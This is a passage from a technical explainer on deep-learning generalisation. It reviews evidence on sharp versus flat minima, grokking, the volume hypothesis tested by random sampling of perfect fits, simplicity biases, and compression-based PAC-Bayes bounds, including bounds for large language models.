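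Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, provided the best-known evidence. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and with batches containing 10% of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. Training accuracy was above 98% in every case. They measured sharpness by the largest rise in training loss within a tiny box around the solution, as a percentage of one plus the loss. Four of the networks gave these averages:

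| Task | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Speech sounds (TIMIT) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| CIFAR-10, deeper network | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| CIFAR-100, deeper network | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Small batches gave flatter solutions and better predictions every time, but the size of one difference is a poor guide to the size of the other. On MNIST, sharpness differed by a factor of more than 160, while accuracy differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

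Larger batches also mean fewer updates per pass through the data. On CIFAR-10, a batch of 10% of the training set allows ten updates per pass, compared with about 195 for batches of 256. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, reduced the accuracy gap between large-batch and small-batch training by adjusting the step size and training for more updates. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports the stronger claim that the gap comes entirely from too few updates.

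### Matching SGD without gradient noise

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, removed the batch noise completely. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with slopes computed from all 50,000 pictures, then changed the training procedure in stages:

| Training | Updates | Accuracy on held-out pictures |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
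| Full batch, otherwise the same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training with an adjusted step size | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a cap on the length of each slope vector | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and larger steps | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The penalty imitates an effect of SGD. With steps that are small but not tiny, SGD behaves approximately as though it minimised

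$$L(w) + \frac{s}{4m}\sum_{b=1}^{m}\|\nabla L_b(w)\|^2,$$

where $L$ is the full training loss, $m$ is the number of batches and $\nabla L_b$ is the list of slopes for batch $b$. Suppose that two batches have slopes of +1 and −1 at some point. Their average is zero, so full-batch training can stop there, but the penalty is positive. It therefore favours weights where every batch has a small slope.

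With the cap added, the training loss was about as low as with SGD. Most of the original 20-point gap therefore came from poor optimisation rather than from a choice between equally good fits. The penalty and larger steps closed the last 1.8 points. Adding the same penalty to SGD barely changed its accuracy, which suggests that SGD already has most of the penalty's effect.

All the runs in the table used random data augmentation, another source of noise. When Geiping and colleagues replaced it with ten fixed copies of the dataset, each altered in advance, full-batch training reached 95.11% and SGD 95.20%. Without any augmentation, full-batch training reached 89.17% and SGD reached 90.07% after retuning.

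Gradient noise is therefore not necessary for good generalisation on this task. But the bias SGD introduces may still matter, because the experiment replaced it with an explicit penalty. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of flatness from other causes, since the loss around the improved full-batch solutions looked flatter too.

### Rescaling changes the sharpness but not the predictions

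In the two-weight network, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input, so they have the same test error, but the sharpness is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues extended this to deep ReLU networks in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). Multiplying the weights in one layer by a positive number and dividing those in the next layer by the same number leaves the function unchanged. They proved that this rescaling can make any minimum with non-zero curvature arbitrarily sharp.

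Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region doesn't solve the problem. The rescaled copies of a solution form an unbounded valley, so this volume is infinite for every minimum, except in trivial cases where a whole layer is zero.

Sharpness alone therefore can't determine how well a network generalises. In the step-size example, large steps reduced the sharpness from 16 to 2.3 without changing any predictions. Among the solutions that training actually finds, the flatter ones may still predict better. A measure that is unaffected by rescaling might also predict generalisation better than sharpness does. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar counterexample to a second measure that Keskar and colleagues used, which is based on the loss along randomly chosen directions only.

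### Whether flatter networks predict better

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptive sharpness, a measure that limits each weight's change to a fixed percentage of its size. Raising both weights in the example by 1% raises the output by about 2% at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so the two solutions are equally sharp by this measure. The paper compared only networks with the same architecture and training set, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the sharper network always has the higher test error and −1 if it always has the lower one.

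- They tested 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation was close to zero or negative, depending on how they scaled the outputs.
- Among 72 versions of CLIP, a pretrained image model, fine-tuned on ImageNet, sharpness did not predict ordinary test error. On altered or unusual pictures, the flatter models tended to do worse.
- For 50 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed, the correlation never exceeded 0.04. On one set of unusual sentences, their errors ranged from 45% to 95%.

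Many of the ImageNet models had not fitted their training data, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with a training error of at most 1%. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation settings, flatter networks did predict better. Across all the ResNets, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 with one way of scaling the outputs and −0.36 with the other. For the transformers, it was not strongly positive even among networks with the same augmentation settings. Sharpness mostly tracked the step size, which can help or harm generalisation depending on the task.

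In diagonal linear networks, the most useful measure of sharpness depends on the data, which suggests why no single measure works. With suitable scaling, average sharpness equals the sum of the absolute weights of the linear model, while worst-case sharpness equals its largest absolute weight. The sum is a good guide when only a few features matter, and the largest weight is a good guide when many matter about equally.

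A comparison across training sets gives even clearer counterexamples. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained one network on 60 MNIST digits and another on all 60,000. Both fit the 60 digits, but their test accuracies were about 67.5% and 97.7%. To measure flatness, they moved each network's weights in 500 random directions and recorded the distance at which the loss on the 60 digits passed a threshold. This distance was much shorter for the more accurate network, so its minimum was sharper. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10.

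Sharper solutions can still be worse. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled pictures to the training set, the networks were sharper and predicted badly. With the training data fixed, smaller batches and a method that seeks flat regions led to flatter solutions and better accuracy. Flatness can therefore be a useful guide when comparing training methods on the same data, but it doesn't generally explain why networks generalise well. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) argues that analysing any single solution may be inadequate while the weights are still oscillating. Its bound on the generalisation gap depends on the fractal dimension of the set of weights that training moves among, rather than on the number of parameters.

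### Grokking

Sometimes a network fits all its training data, predicts no better than chance on new data for a long time, and then suddenly predicts almost perfectly. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 for small transformers learning arithmetic and called it grokking. Grokking is useful evidence because the same network, trained on the same data, moves from a perfect fit that predicts badly to one that predicts well.

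A standard example is addition modulo 97, where sums wrap around after 96, so 60 + 50 gives 13. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer ReLU network on 40% of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers, using full-batch gradient descent and a little weight decay. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, while test accuracy stayed near chance, about 1%. After roughly ten times as many steps, test accuracy jumped to 100%. Since there were no random batches, gradient noise can't have caused the jump.

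Lyu and colleagues explain grokking by two biases that act at different times. Suppose that the starting weights are some fixed values multiplied by a large number $\alpha$. The weights are then so large that a tiny relative change is enough to fit every label, and the network behaves like a kernel machine. Meanwhile, weight decay of strength $\lambda$ shrinks the weights in proportion to $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $t$ is training time. At about

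$$t = \frac{\ln \alpha}{\lambda},$$

the advantage of the large starting scale is gone, and fitting the labels requires a big change in the direction of the weights. Training then moves towards a KKT point of the minimum-norm problem, or of the max-margin problem for classification.

They prove that, for large enough $\alpha$, the network is still at the kernel solution at 99% of this time and can reach such a KKT point by 101% of it, which is why the change looks sudden. The 1% margin can be replaced by any other small percentage. The proof needs a smooth network, so it doesn't strictly cover ReLU. A KKT point also may not be the best solution.

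One test trained a product of matrices to fill in a 97 by 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. The early bias fills the missing entries with zeros, while the late bias favours a low-rank table, which the true table is. With $\alpha = 10$, $\lambda = 0.0001$ and a step size of 0.1, the formula predicts a change from the early bias to the late one after about 230,000 steps. In the experiment, the model fitted the known entries in about ten steps, and the test loss dropped after about a million steps.

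Longer training helps only if the bias late in training suits the data. Lyu and colleagues trained a diagonal network on 256 examples with 100,000 features, only three of which mattered. The late bias towards a small sum of absolute weights suited this problem, and test accuracy eventually jumped to 100%. They then built a problem with a large Euclidean margin between the classes, which suited the early bias. Test accuracy first reached 100%, then fell to nearly 50% while the network still fitted all its training data, which they call misgrokking.

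Weight decay affects the timing of the jump in test accuracy as the theory predicts. In the modular addition experiment, more weight decay made the jump come earlier, although too much stopped the network from fitting the training data. Larger starting weights delayed the jump. With no weight decay, the network still learned to generalise, but test accuracy rose gradually. In this account, then, weight decay makes the improvement sudden but is not needed for generalisation.

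Fan and colleagues tested whether grokking is a move to a flatter solution. They trained a network with one hidden layer on about a third of the input pairs for modular addition. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss barely changed and test accuracy rose sharply, but the low-loss region around the weights shrank. That region had already been shrinking steadily before test accuracy began to rise. This is evidence against the idea that training wanders at random until it finds a large flat region. The result fits better with earlier studies in which networks gradually build a general method for the arithmetic and later remove what they had memorised. Fan and colleagues suggest that the final network predicts well because its method is simple, even though small changes to the weights easily disrupt it.

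## Whether gradient descent or the architecture supplies the bias

Step size, starting weights and weight decay all affect which perfect fit training reaches. But if nearly all of a network's perfect fits predict new data well, it hardly matters which one training reaches, and generalisation comes from the architecture. One way to test this is to pick a perfect fit at random, without gradients, and measure how well it predicts new data.

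### What the volume hypothesis claims

Choose a distribution over weight settings, such as the one that supplies the starting weights for training. This is the prior. Then discard every setting that gets any training example wrong. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, define the volume of a set of weight settings as its share of the probability that remains. The volume hypothesis is that settings that predict well have a much larger volume than settings that don't. In other words,

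$$\Pr(\text{test error} \le \varepsilon \mid \text{training error} = 0)$$

is close to 1 for some usefully small $\varepsilon$. Whether this is true can depend on the prior, the architecture, the training set and the choice of $\varepsilon$.

The hypothesis concerns the total volume of good solutions, so it doesn't require them to lie in large, flat basins. Suppose one basin of volume 50 predicts badly, while a million basins, each of volume 0.01, predict well. The good basins have a total volume of 10,000, so a perfect fit chosen at random predicts well 99.5% of the time, even though the largest and flattest basin is a bad one. Fan and colleagues make the same point, although they measured the size of individual basins.

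It also doesn't mean that training reaches solutions in proportion to their volume. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) call this kind of claim the strong volume hypothesis and think it is probably false for real networks. They find a weaker version more plausible, in which the chance of ending up in a basin is proportional to its volume, but the position within the basin depends on the optimiser.

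### Guess and Check

The most direct test is Guess and Check, which draws all of a network's weights at random, checks whether the network fits the training set, and repeats until it finds one that does. Since it never computes a gradient, it can't favour solutions that are easy to reach by gradient descent. Any tendency of the resulting networks to predict well on new data must come from the architecture and the distribution the weights are drawn from.

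If a random network fits the training set with probability $p$, Guess and Check needs $1/p$ draws on average to find one that does. If networks labelled pictures uniformly at random, fitting 32 pictures in two classes would take about 4 billion draws, and fitting 30 pictures in ten classes would take $10^{30}$. Real networks don't behave exactly this way, but the number of draws still grows exponentially with the number of pictures, so researchers have used Guess and Check only on a few dozen pictures from two classes.

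Chiang, Ni and colleagues introduced the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023). They fitted LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, to between 2 and 32 training pictures from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The network could fit the training pictures perfectly and still get 10,000 test pictures wrong, but perfect fits chosen at random predicted about as well as those found by SGD.

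For that comparison, Chiang and colleagues rescaled each layer's weights to a standard length and compared only networks with similar training loss after rescaling. They acknowledge in their slides that SGD does much better without this matching, because most random fits have a higher loss. The volume hypothesis is about all perfect fits, so the unmatched comparison is more relevant to it.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a second problem. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights spread evenly between −1 and 1, which are unusually large for such a network. The network's outputs are then so large that the loss almost vanishes once every training picture is classified correctly, and training effectively stops with some pictures barely on the correct side of the boundary. Guess and Check doesn't have this problem, because multiplying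 all the weights in a ReLU layer by the same positive number changes the size of the outputs but not which class has the highest one.

Peleg and Hein used each method to train 2,000 networks on 16 pictures of zeros and sevens. With the large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test pictures and Guess and Check 82.8%. With a standard starting scale, SGD reached 96.3%. SGD also improved nearly all the networks that Guess and Check had found, although they already fitted every training picture.

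Peleg and Hein then varied the width and depth of three architectures, with up to 32 training pictures. Wider networks predicted better when trained with SGD. Randomly sampled networks that fitted the data predicted about equally well at every width, and the chance of sampling one also stayed about the same. The benefit of width in these experiments therefore came from SGD, which found solutions with larger margins as the networks widened. Adding depth worsened the predictions of the randomly sampled networks and didn't help the networks trained with SGD, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful with more data.

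### Counting copies of a smaller network

Random fits can also be studied mathematically, with no limit on the size of the training set. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that they usually predict well if a much narrower network could have produced the labels. The argument extends the classical bound for a finite list of candidates:

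1. Write down the sequence of random guesses before seeing the training set.
2. Let $p$ be the probability that a guess computes exactly the true function. Such a guess fits any training set without label noise, so Guess and Check usually stops within about $1/p$ guesses.
3. The procedure is therefore choosing from about $1/p$ candidates fixed in advance. With $n$ training examples, its error is at most about $\ln(1/p)/n$, plus a term for confidence.

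The bound is useful only if $p$ isn't too small, and a wide network can copy a narrow one in a huge number of ways. Suppose each input has 20 numbers and a network with 5 hidden units produces the labels. The network we sample has 1,000 hidden units and 21,000 weights, each of which can take four values, including zero. To copy the small network, 5 of the units need the right values for their 105 weights, and the other 995 need an output weight of zero. The remaining 19,900 weights can take any of the four values, because they feed into units that don't affect the output.

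So $p$ is at least $4^{-1{,}100}$, and $\ln(1/p)$ is at most about 1,525. Roughly 15,400 examples are then enough for an error below 10% with 95% confidence, by the bound of Buzaglo and colleagues. A bound that counted every setting of the 21,000 weights would require about 291,000 examples. The sampling procedure has no rule that favours small networks, but functions that a small network can compute take up far more of the weight space.

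The main theorem requires noiseless labels and weights restricted to a finite set of values. For two-layer networks, a margin condition can replace the restriction on the weights. *Deep lifts* extends the noiseless-label result to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. With continuous weights, the settings that exactly copy the network producing the labels usually have zero volume, so the proof counts settings that come close enough. If a network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can produce the labels, the error of a random fit in a network of width $W$ and depth $D$ is at most about $wdWD/n$, up to constants and logarithms. The larger network has roughly $W^2D$ weights, so this bound improves on one based on the number of weights when $wd$ is much smaller than $W$.

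For some models, randomly chosen weights that fit the training data perfectly can also have exactly zero error on new data. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025) prove this for noiseless regression with smooth activation functions in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*. The error reaches zero once the number of examples exceeds the number of weights minus the number of directions in which the weights can vary without changing the true function. A linear regression with 100 weights usually has no such directions, so it needs at most 101 examples. Redundant units in a neural network add such directions, which can offset the extra examples their weights would otherwise require.

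Nobody knows whether a small enough network could produce the labels in real datasets. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated what their bound would require for ResNet50, a standard image classifier with an error of about 25% on ImageNet. A network with a twentieth of ResNet50's channels in each layer, or about 159,000 weights, would have to produce the labels. That seems unlikely, since the small network would also have to reproduce ImageNet's many wrong labels.

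### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Alexander and colleagues studied matrix factorisation with an unknown low-rank table, as in the film-ratings example, and proved that random fits can be worse than the ones gradient descent finds. As the matrices get wider, random fits get worse until they predict no better than a random product chosen without looking at the data. The fits that gradient descent finds from small starting weights still predict well.

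The reason is clearest for a product of two matrices. Each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms, one for each hidden unit. With enough units, the entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so matching the known entries does not help predict the others.

Depth has the opposite effect. A long product of random matrices stretches inputs far more in one direction than in any other, which brings it close to rank one. Random weights therefore tend to produce low-rank tables even before any data is used. Alexander and colleagues proved that the error of a random fit tends to zero as depth grows, under conditions that include using no activation function and rescaling the weights to keep the product at a fixed size.

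The result on width is consistent with that of Buzaglo and colleagues, whose bound also gets worse as the sampled network widens. In the example above, every extra hidden unit adds one output weight that has to be zero. If the network keeps growing while the number of examples stays fixed, the bound eventually guarantees nothing. The results on depth are harder to reconcile with those of Peleg and Hein, whose deeper networks did worse. Their experiments used nonlinear networks and real images, so depth doesn't seem to have one general effect.

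### Estimating the volume for larger training sets

Methods from statistical physics can measure volumes that are too small for Guess and Check to find. In physics, entropy is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that produce the same overall state. Here the arrangements are weight settings, and the state is a combination of training and test performance. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) reported that typical perfect fits of a small network had much higher test accuracy than those found by training. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that typical solutions with low training loss generally did better than those reached by SGD on several tasks. The advantage was larger in narrower networks, and in one task it disappeared in wide enough ones.

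Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that these results differed from those of Peleg and Hein because the training sets were larger. They estimated the density of states, which is the number of weight settings that reach each combination of training and test accuracy. Each weight was either +1 or −1, and their base model had 75,958 weights, so the total number of settings has almost 23,000 digits.

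They estimated the density with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk through the weight settings:

1. Start with the same estimated count for every combination of accuracies.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically between three and nine, and measure both accuracies again.
3. Always accept the change if the new combination has a lower estimated count than the old one. Otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the old count divided by the new one.
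4. Multiply the estimated count of the current combination by a fixed factor, which discourages the walk from returning.
5. When the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, reduce the factor and continue.

Common combinations get high estimates, which pushes the walk towards rare ones. By the end, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts. To save time, Pakman and colleagues considered only settings with at most five training errors and a limited range of test accuracies. The density of perfect fits peaked sharply at one test accuracy, so a random perfect fit would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to that value.

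They compared this accuracy with that of binary networks trained using gradients, either from the full training set or from small batches. The base model gave these test accuracies on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures:

| Dataset | Training pictures | Random perfect fit | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
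| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

With more training data, the advantage of full-batch gradient descent on MNIST fell from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5. It also shrank overall for a deeper and a wider model, though not always steadily. The deeper model's advantage on MNIST rose from 8.3 points with 300 images to 12.6 with 600. The peak in the density also narrowed with more data, so random perfect fits differed less from one another.

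The accuracy gap on MNIST narrowed partly because both methods were getting closer to 100%. With 30 pictures, a random fit of the base model made 1.7 times as many test errors as full-batch gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

Gradient-based training did better for every model, dataset and training-set size. Full-batch training usually did better than SGD, so batch noise can't explain the advantage. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data accumulate. This could explain the conflicting results, but Yang and colleagues also used different networks and a different sampling method. Nobody has shown that the gap in the binary networks would close with more data.

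### Many weight settings, few functions

Random weights could favour good predictions because many different weight settings compute the same function. The parameter-function map is the rule that assigns a function to each weight setting. If it assigns simple functions to far more settings than complicated ones, choosing weights at random produces simple functions more often than choosing functions at random would. The copies of a small network in the counting argument are one example.

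Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied this with networks that take seven binary digits and output 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore $2^{128}$ possible functions. They measured a function's complexity $K$ by how far its list of 128 outputs can be compressed. Valle-Pérez and colleagues had found in 2019 that the probability of drawing a function $f$ with random weights is at most about

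$$2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. A function that always outputs 0 is therefore far more likely than any particular irregular one.

There are far more complicated functions than simple ones, since the number with complexity $K$ grows roughly like $2^K$. A preference for simple functions has to be strong enough to offset this growth. Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of this preference in networks with tanh activations by changing the spread of the random weights. With a standard deviation of 1, the preference nearly offset the growth, and random networks produced simple and complicated functions about equally often. With a standard deviation of 8, they produced mostly complicated functions, even though each of the simplest functions was still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function.

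They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks fitted every label. The networks with the weaker preference predicted simple target functions much worse on the other 64 inputs. Both did badly on very complicated targets. Choosing at random among all the functions that fit the training labels, with no preference for simple ones, did no better than chance.

The scale of the initial weights also affects how gradient descent behaves, so the difference between trained networks doesn't by itself isolate the architecture's effect. But Mingard and colleagues also predicted the complexity of the learned functions from random sampling and the target function, without training any networks, and their predictions matched the main trends after SGD. In 2021, Mingard and others had found that SGD reaches functions with roughly the same probabilities as random sampling.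 Peleg and Hein object that the approximation behind that comparison assumes infinitely wide networks.

Pakman and colleagues argue that the large volume of good solutions is a consequence of this preference for simple functions, not a separate explanation. Volume alone can't guarantee good predictions, because which functions predict well depends on the task. (Whether a preference for simplicity is enough to explain good prediction is a further question.)

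### What this can say about full-size networks

Mingard and colleagues separate the question of why overparameterised networks generalise at all from the question of why some generalise better than others. The evidence that the architecture supplies the bias is much stronger for the first question. When the base model's weights are chosen at random from those that fit 600 MNIST images perfectly, it scores 75%, compared with 10% for guessing. On the second question, however, gradient descent more than halves the remaining errors, which is a large improvement in practice.

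Neither sampling method can come close to testing a modern network. Pakman and colleagues' slowest run took 645 hours with 600 pictures and about 152,000 binary weights. Scherlis and Belrose estimate a chance of about 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ of drawing a network that behaves almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a very small language model. Networks that merely fit the same data equally well may be far more common, but still much too rare to find by guessing.

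Scherlis and Belrose can estimate the volume of the region around one trained network, even for large models. As expected, they found that networks that overfit and predict badly occupy smaller regions. But they can't tell from this how many other regions exist, so they can't determine what share of all perfect fits predict well. For full-size networks, that share remains unknown, and so does the size of gradient descent's advantage over a random perfect fit.

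## Whether a preference for simple solutions explains good prediction

Gradient descent and the architecture both favour some perfect fits over others. Many researchers explain good prediction by adding that the favoured fits are simple. The explanation has three premises:

1. Training prefers some perfect fits to others.
2. The fits it prefers are simple.
3. Simple fits predict new data well.

Training methods favour some perfect fits over others. This has been proved for linear models, and in experiments different training methods reach perfect fits with very different test errors. Whether the favoured fits are simple, and whether their simplicity explains good prediction, depends on what "simple" means. Some researchers mean a weight vector with a small norm, some a smooth function, and others a model with a short description.

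### Soft inductive biases

Wilson argues that interpolation requires no new theory. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method favour one prediction over another when both are consistent with the data. A restriction bias rules out some functions, for example by allowing only straight lines. A soft inductive bias allows every function but favours some. Wilson recommends a very flexible model with a soft bias towards simple functions, because it can fit simple data with a simple function and still use complicated functions when the data require them.

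His main example is a polynomial of order 150,

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=0}^{150} w_j x^j,$$

with a penalty of $\sum_j 2^j w_j^2$, so each extra power of $x$ costs twice as much as the one before. This model gave reasonable fits to two smooth curves, and it could also fit pure noise perfectly.

Two data points are enough to see the effect of the penalty. Suppose $f(0) = 0$ and $f(1) = 1$, and take the perfect fit with the smallest penalty. If every power costs the same, the fit divides the weight equally among 150 powers and predicts about 0.007 at $x = 0.5$. With the doubling penalty, the fit is $x/2 + x^2/4 + x^3/8 + \dots$, which predicts 0.33. If each power costs ten times as much as the one before, the prediction is 0.47, close to the 0.5 of a straight line. (Wilson describes such a model as choosing the exact straight line when the data lie on one, but here it only comes close.)

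In neural networks too, a soft preference for simple functions can replace a hard limit on complexity. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 100 of the 128 inputs in their binary-digit task and discarded any learned function above a chosen complexity. Test error was lowest when this limit equalled the complexity of the true function. Raising the limit above that level steadily increased the error of a learner that chose at random among the functions that fit the training data. It had little effect on the network with the stronger preference for simple functions, because that network rarely learned complicated ones.

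### A bound based on description length

Wilson's formal argument uses the countable-hypothesis bound. Before seeing any data, we give every possible model $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. These weights are the prior. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every model satisfies

$$\text{true error} - \text{training error} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln \frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}},$$

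where $n$ is the number of training examples. The proof is short. For one model fixed in advance, the chance that the gap exceeds $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. We choose a different $t$ for each model so that this chance equals $P(h)\,\delta$. The weights add up to at most 1, so the chance that any model breaks its own limit is at most $\delta$.

A code for describing models defines a prior in which a model with an $L$-bit description has weight $2^{-L}$. The weights sum to at most 1 if no description is the beginning of another. The ideal description length is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the model. No algorithm can compute it in general, but the size of any compressed file that reproduces the model gives an upper limit, which is enough for the generalisation bound.

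With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a model that compresses to about 1,440 bits (180 bytes) has a generalisation gap of at most 0.1, ignoring the small confidence term. A model that stores 50,000 random ten-way labels needs about 166,000 bits, so its bound is 1.07, which guarantees nothing. The bound can therefore differ between real and random labels, as the randomisation test requires.

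For perfect fits, the same reasoning gives a tighter limit on the true error, $1 - e^{-B/n}$, where $B$ is the numerator in the formula above. The 1,440-bit model then has an error of at most 2%. For the random labels, the limit is 90%, which is the error rate of guessing.

Bounds of this kind can explain why a network predicts well from mostly clean labels, but they cannot show that fitting noise does little harm. Suppose, in the same calculation, that 5% of the training labels are changed to random wrong classes. Any model that fits them all must encode the mistakes, which takes about 22,000 bits on average. Even if the rest of the model takes no space, the tighter limit on the error rate is then 27%, although the best classifier disagrees with only 5% of equally noisy test labels. With 20% wrong labels, the limit is 61%. More data doesn't lower these limits, because the number of mistakes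 grows in proportion. Wilson claims that such bounds account for benign overfitting, but uses the term more loosely, for any model that can fit noise and still predicts well on structured data.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from a single model to a distribution $Q$ over models ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). In the form that Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, use to introduce them, the average gap for models drawn from $Q$ is at most

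$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln (n/\delta) + 2}{2n - 1}}.$$

The KL divergence measures how far $Q$ is from the prior. If many models would do equally well, we don't have to specify which one we mean, and the description gets shorter. For example, if $Q$ is the prior restricted to perfect fits, the divergence is $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the chance that a model drawn from the prior fits the training set perfectly. A larger volume of perfect fits therefore gives a better bound. The same $p$ determines how long Guess and Check takes.

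### How tight the bounds are for real networks

A million weights stored at 32 bits each take up 32 million bits, so useful bounds need extreme compression. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave the first useful guarantees for networks of practical size, using standard training and compression methods. Its ImageNet bound limits the error to 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for guessing. The paper calls its bounds "far from tight" and estimates that, for a tight bound, a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would have to be compressed to about 30 kilobytes, a tenth of the size achieved. At that size, the countable-hypothesis formula would limit the error to about 36%, compared with a true error of 30%.

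Lotfi and colleagues improved on this by training only a small number of adjustable values, which a fixed random matrix turns into changes to all the weights. They also rounded those values to a few levels, which they learned during training. These are their limits on test error:

| Dataset | Guessing | Prior fixed before seeing the data | Prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
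| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The 16.6% bound for CIFAR-10, which Wilson quotes as surprisingly tight, comes from the last column, where a network first trains on part of the data and the bound covers only what it learns afterwards. Lotfi and colleagues show that testing this first network on the remaining data gives guarantees about as good as earlier bounds of the same type. They conclude that such bounds explain no more than the prior alone does, and that priors fixed in advance are more informative about generalisation. The relevant bound for explaining CIFAR-10 is therefore 58.2%, while ordinary networks have errors of around 5%. Lotfi and colleagues' method also accepts some training error in return for a smaller file, so the network with the best bound may not fit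 the training data perfectly.

Language models have far more training data per weight, which makes useful bounds easier to obtain. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion weights. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, report that the compression needed for such bounds made the models write poor text. They treated each token (a word or part of a word) as a data point instead of each document. This let them compress models less and still obtain non-vacuous bounds, for models with up to 70 billion weights.

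Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bounds. Their loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token, measured in nats. Typically, the training loss is about 2 nats and the bound on the gap is about 1.8, while guessing gives a loss of about 11. A training loss of 2 nats corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 14%, but adding the bound on the gap reduces the guaranteed probability to about 2%. The guarantee covers only new tokens drawn after the contexts in the training text, not whole new documents.

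Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found much shorter descriptions by encoding the training process instead of the final weights. A student network generates candidate training text, and a teacher network, which learns from real data, chooses which candidates the student trains on. A list of these choices is enough to rebuild the student, and each choice takes few bits when the two networks nearly agree. For a model with 247 million weights that predicts web text one character at a time, the bound on the gap was 0.26 nats per character, compared with a loss of 4.6 from guessing. Larger models needed fewer bits to reach the same loss, which is good evidence that a model with many parameters can have a short description. The bound applies to the student, but not to a network trained directly on real text.

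The tightest guarantees cover only small changes to an existing model. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) fine-tuned models to check whether other models' outputs are safe. They could describe the smallest change to a model with 8 billion weights in 80 bits. With 50,000 examples, the simple formula would limit the gap to about 2.4 percentage points, again ignoring the confidence term. But the calculation takes the pretrained model as given, so it explains why the fine-tuning generalises but not how the original model became useful.

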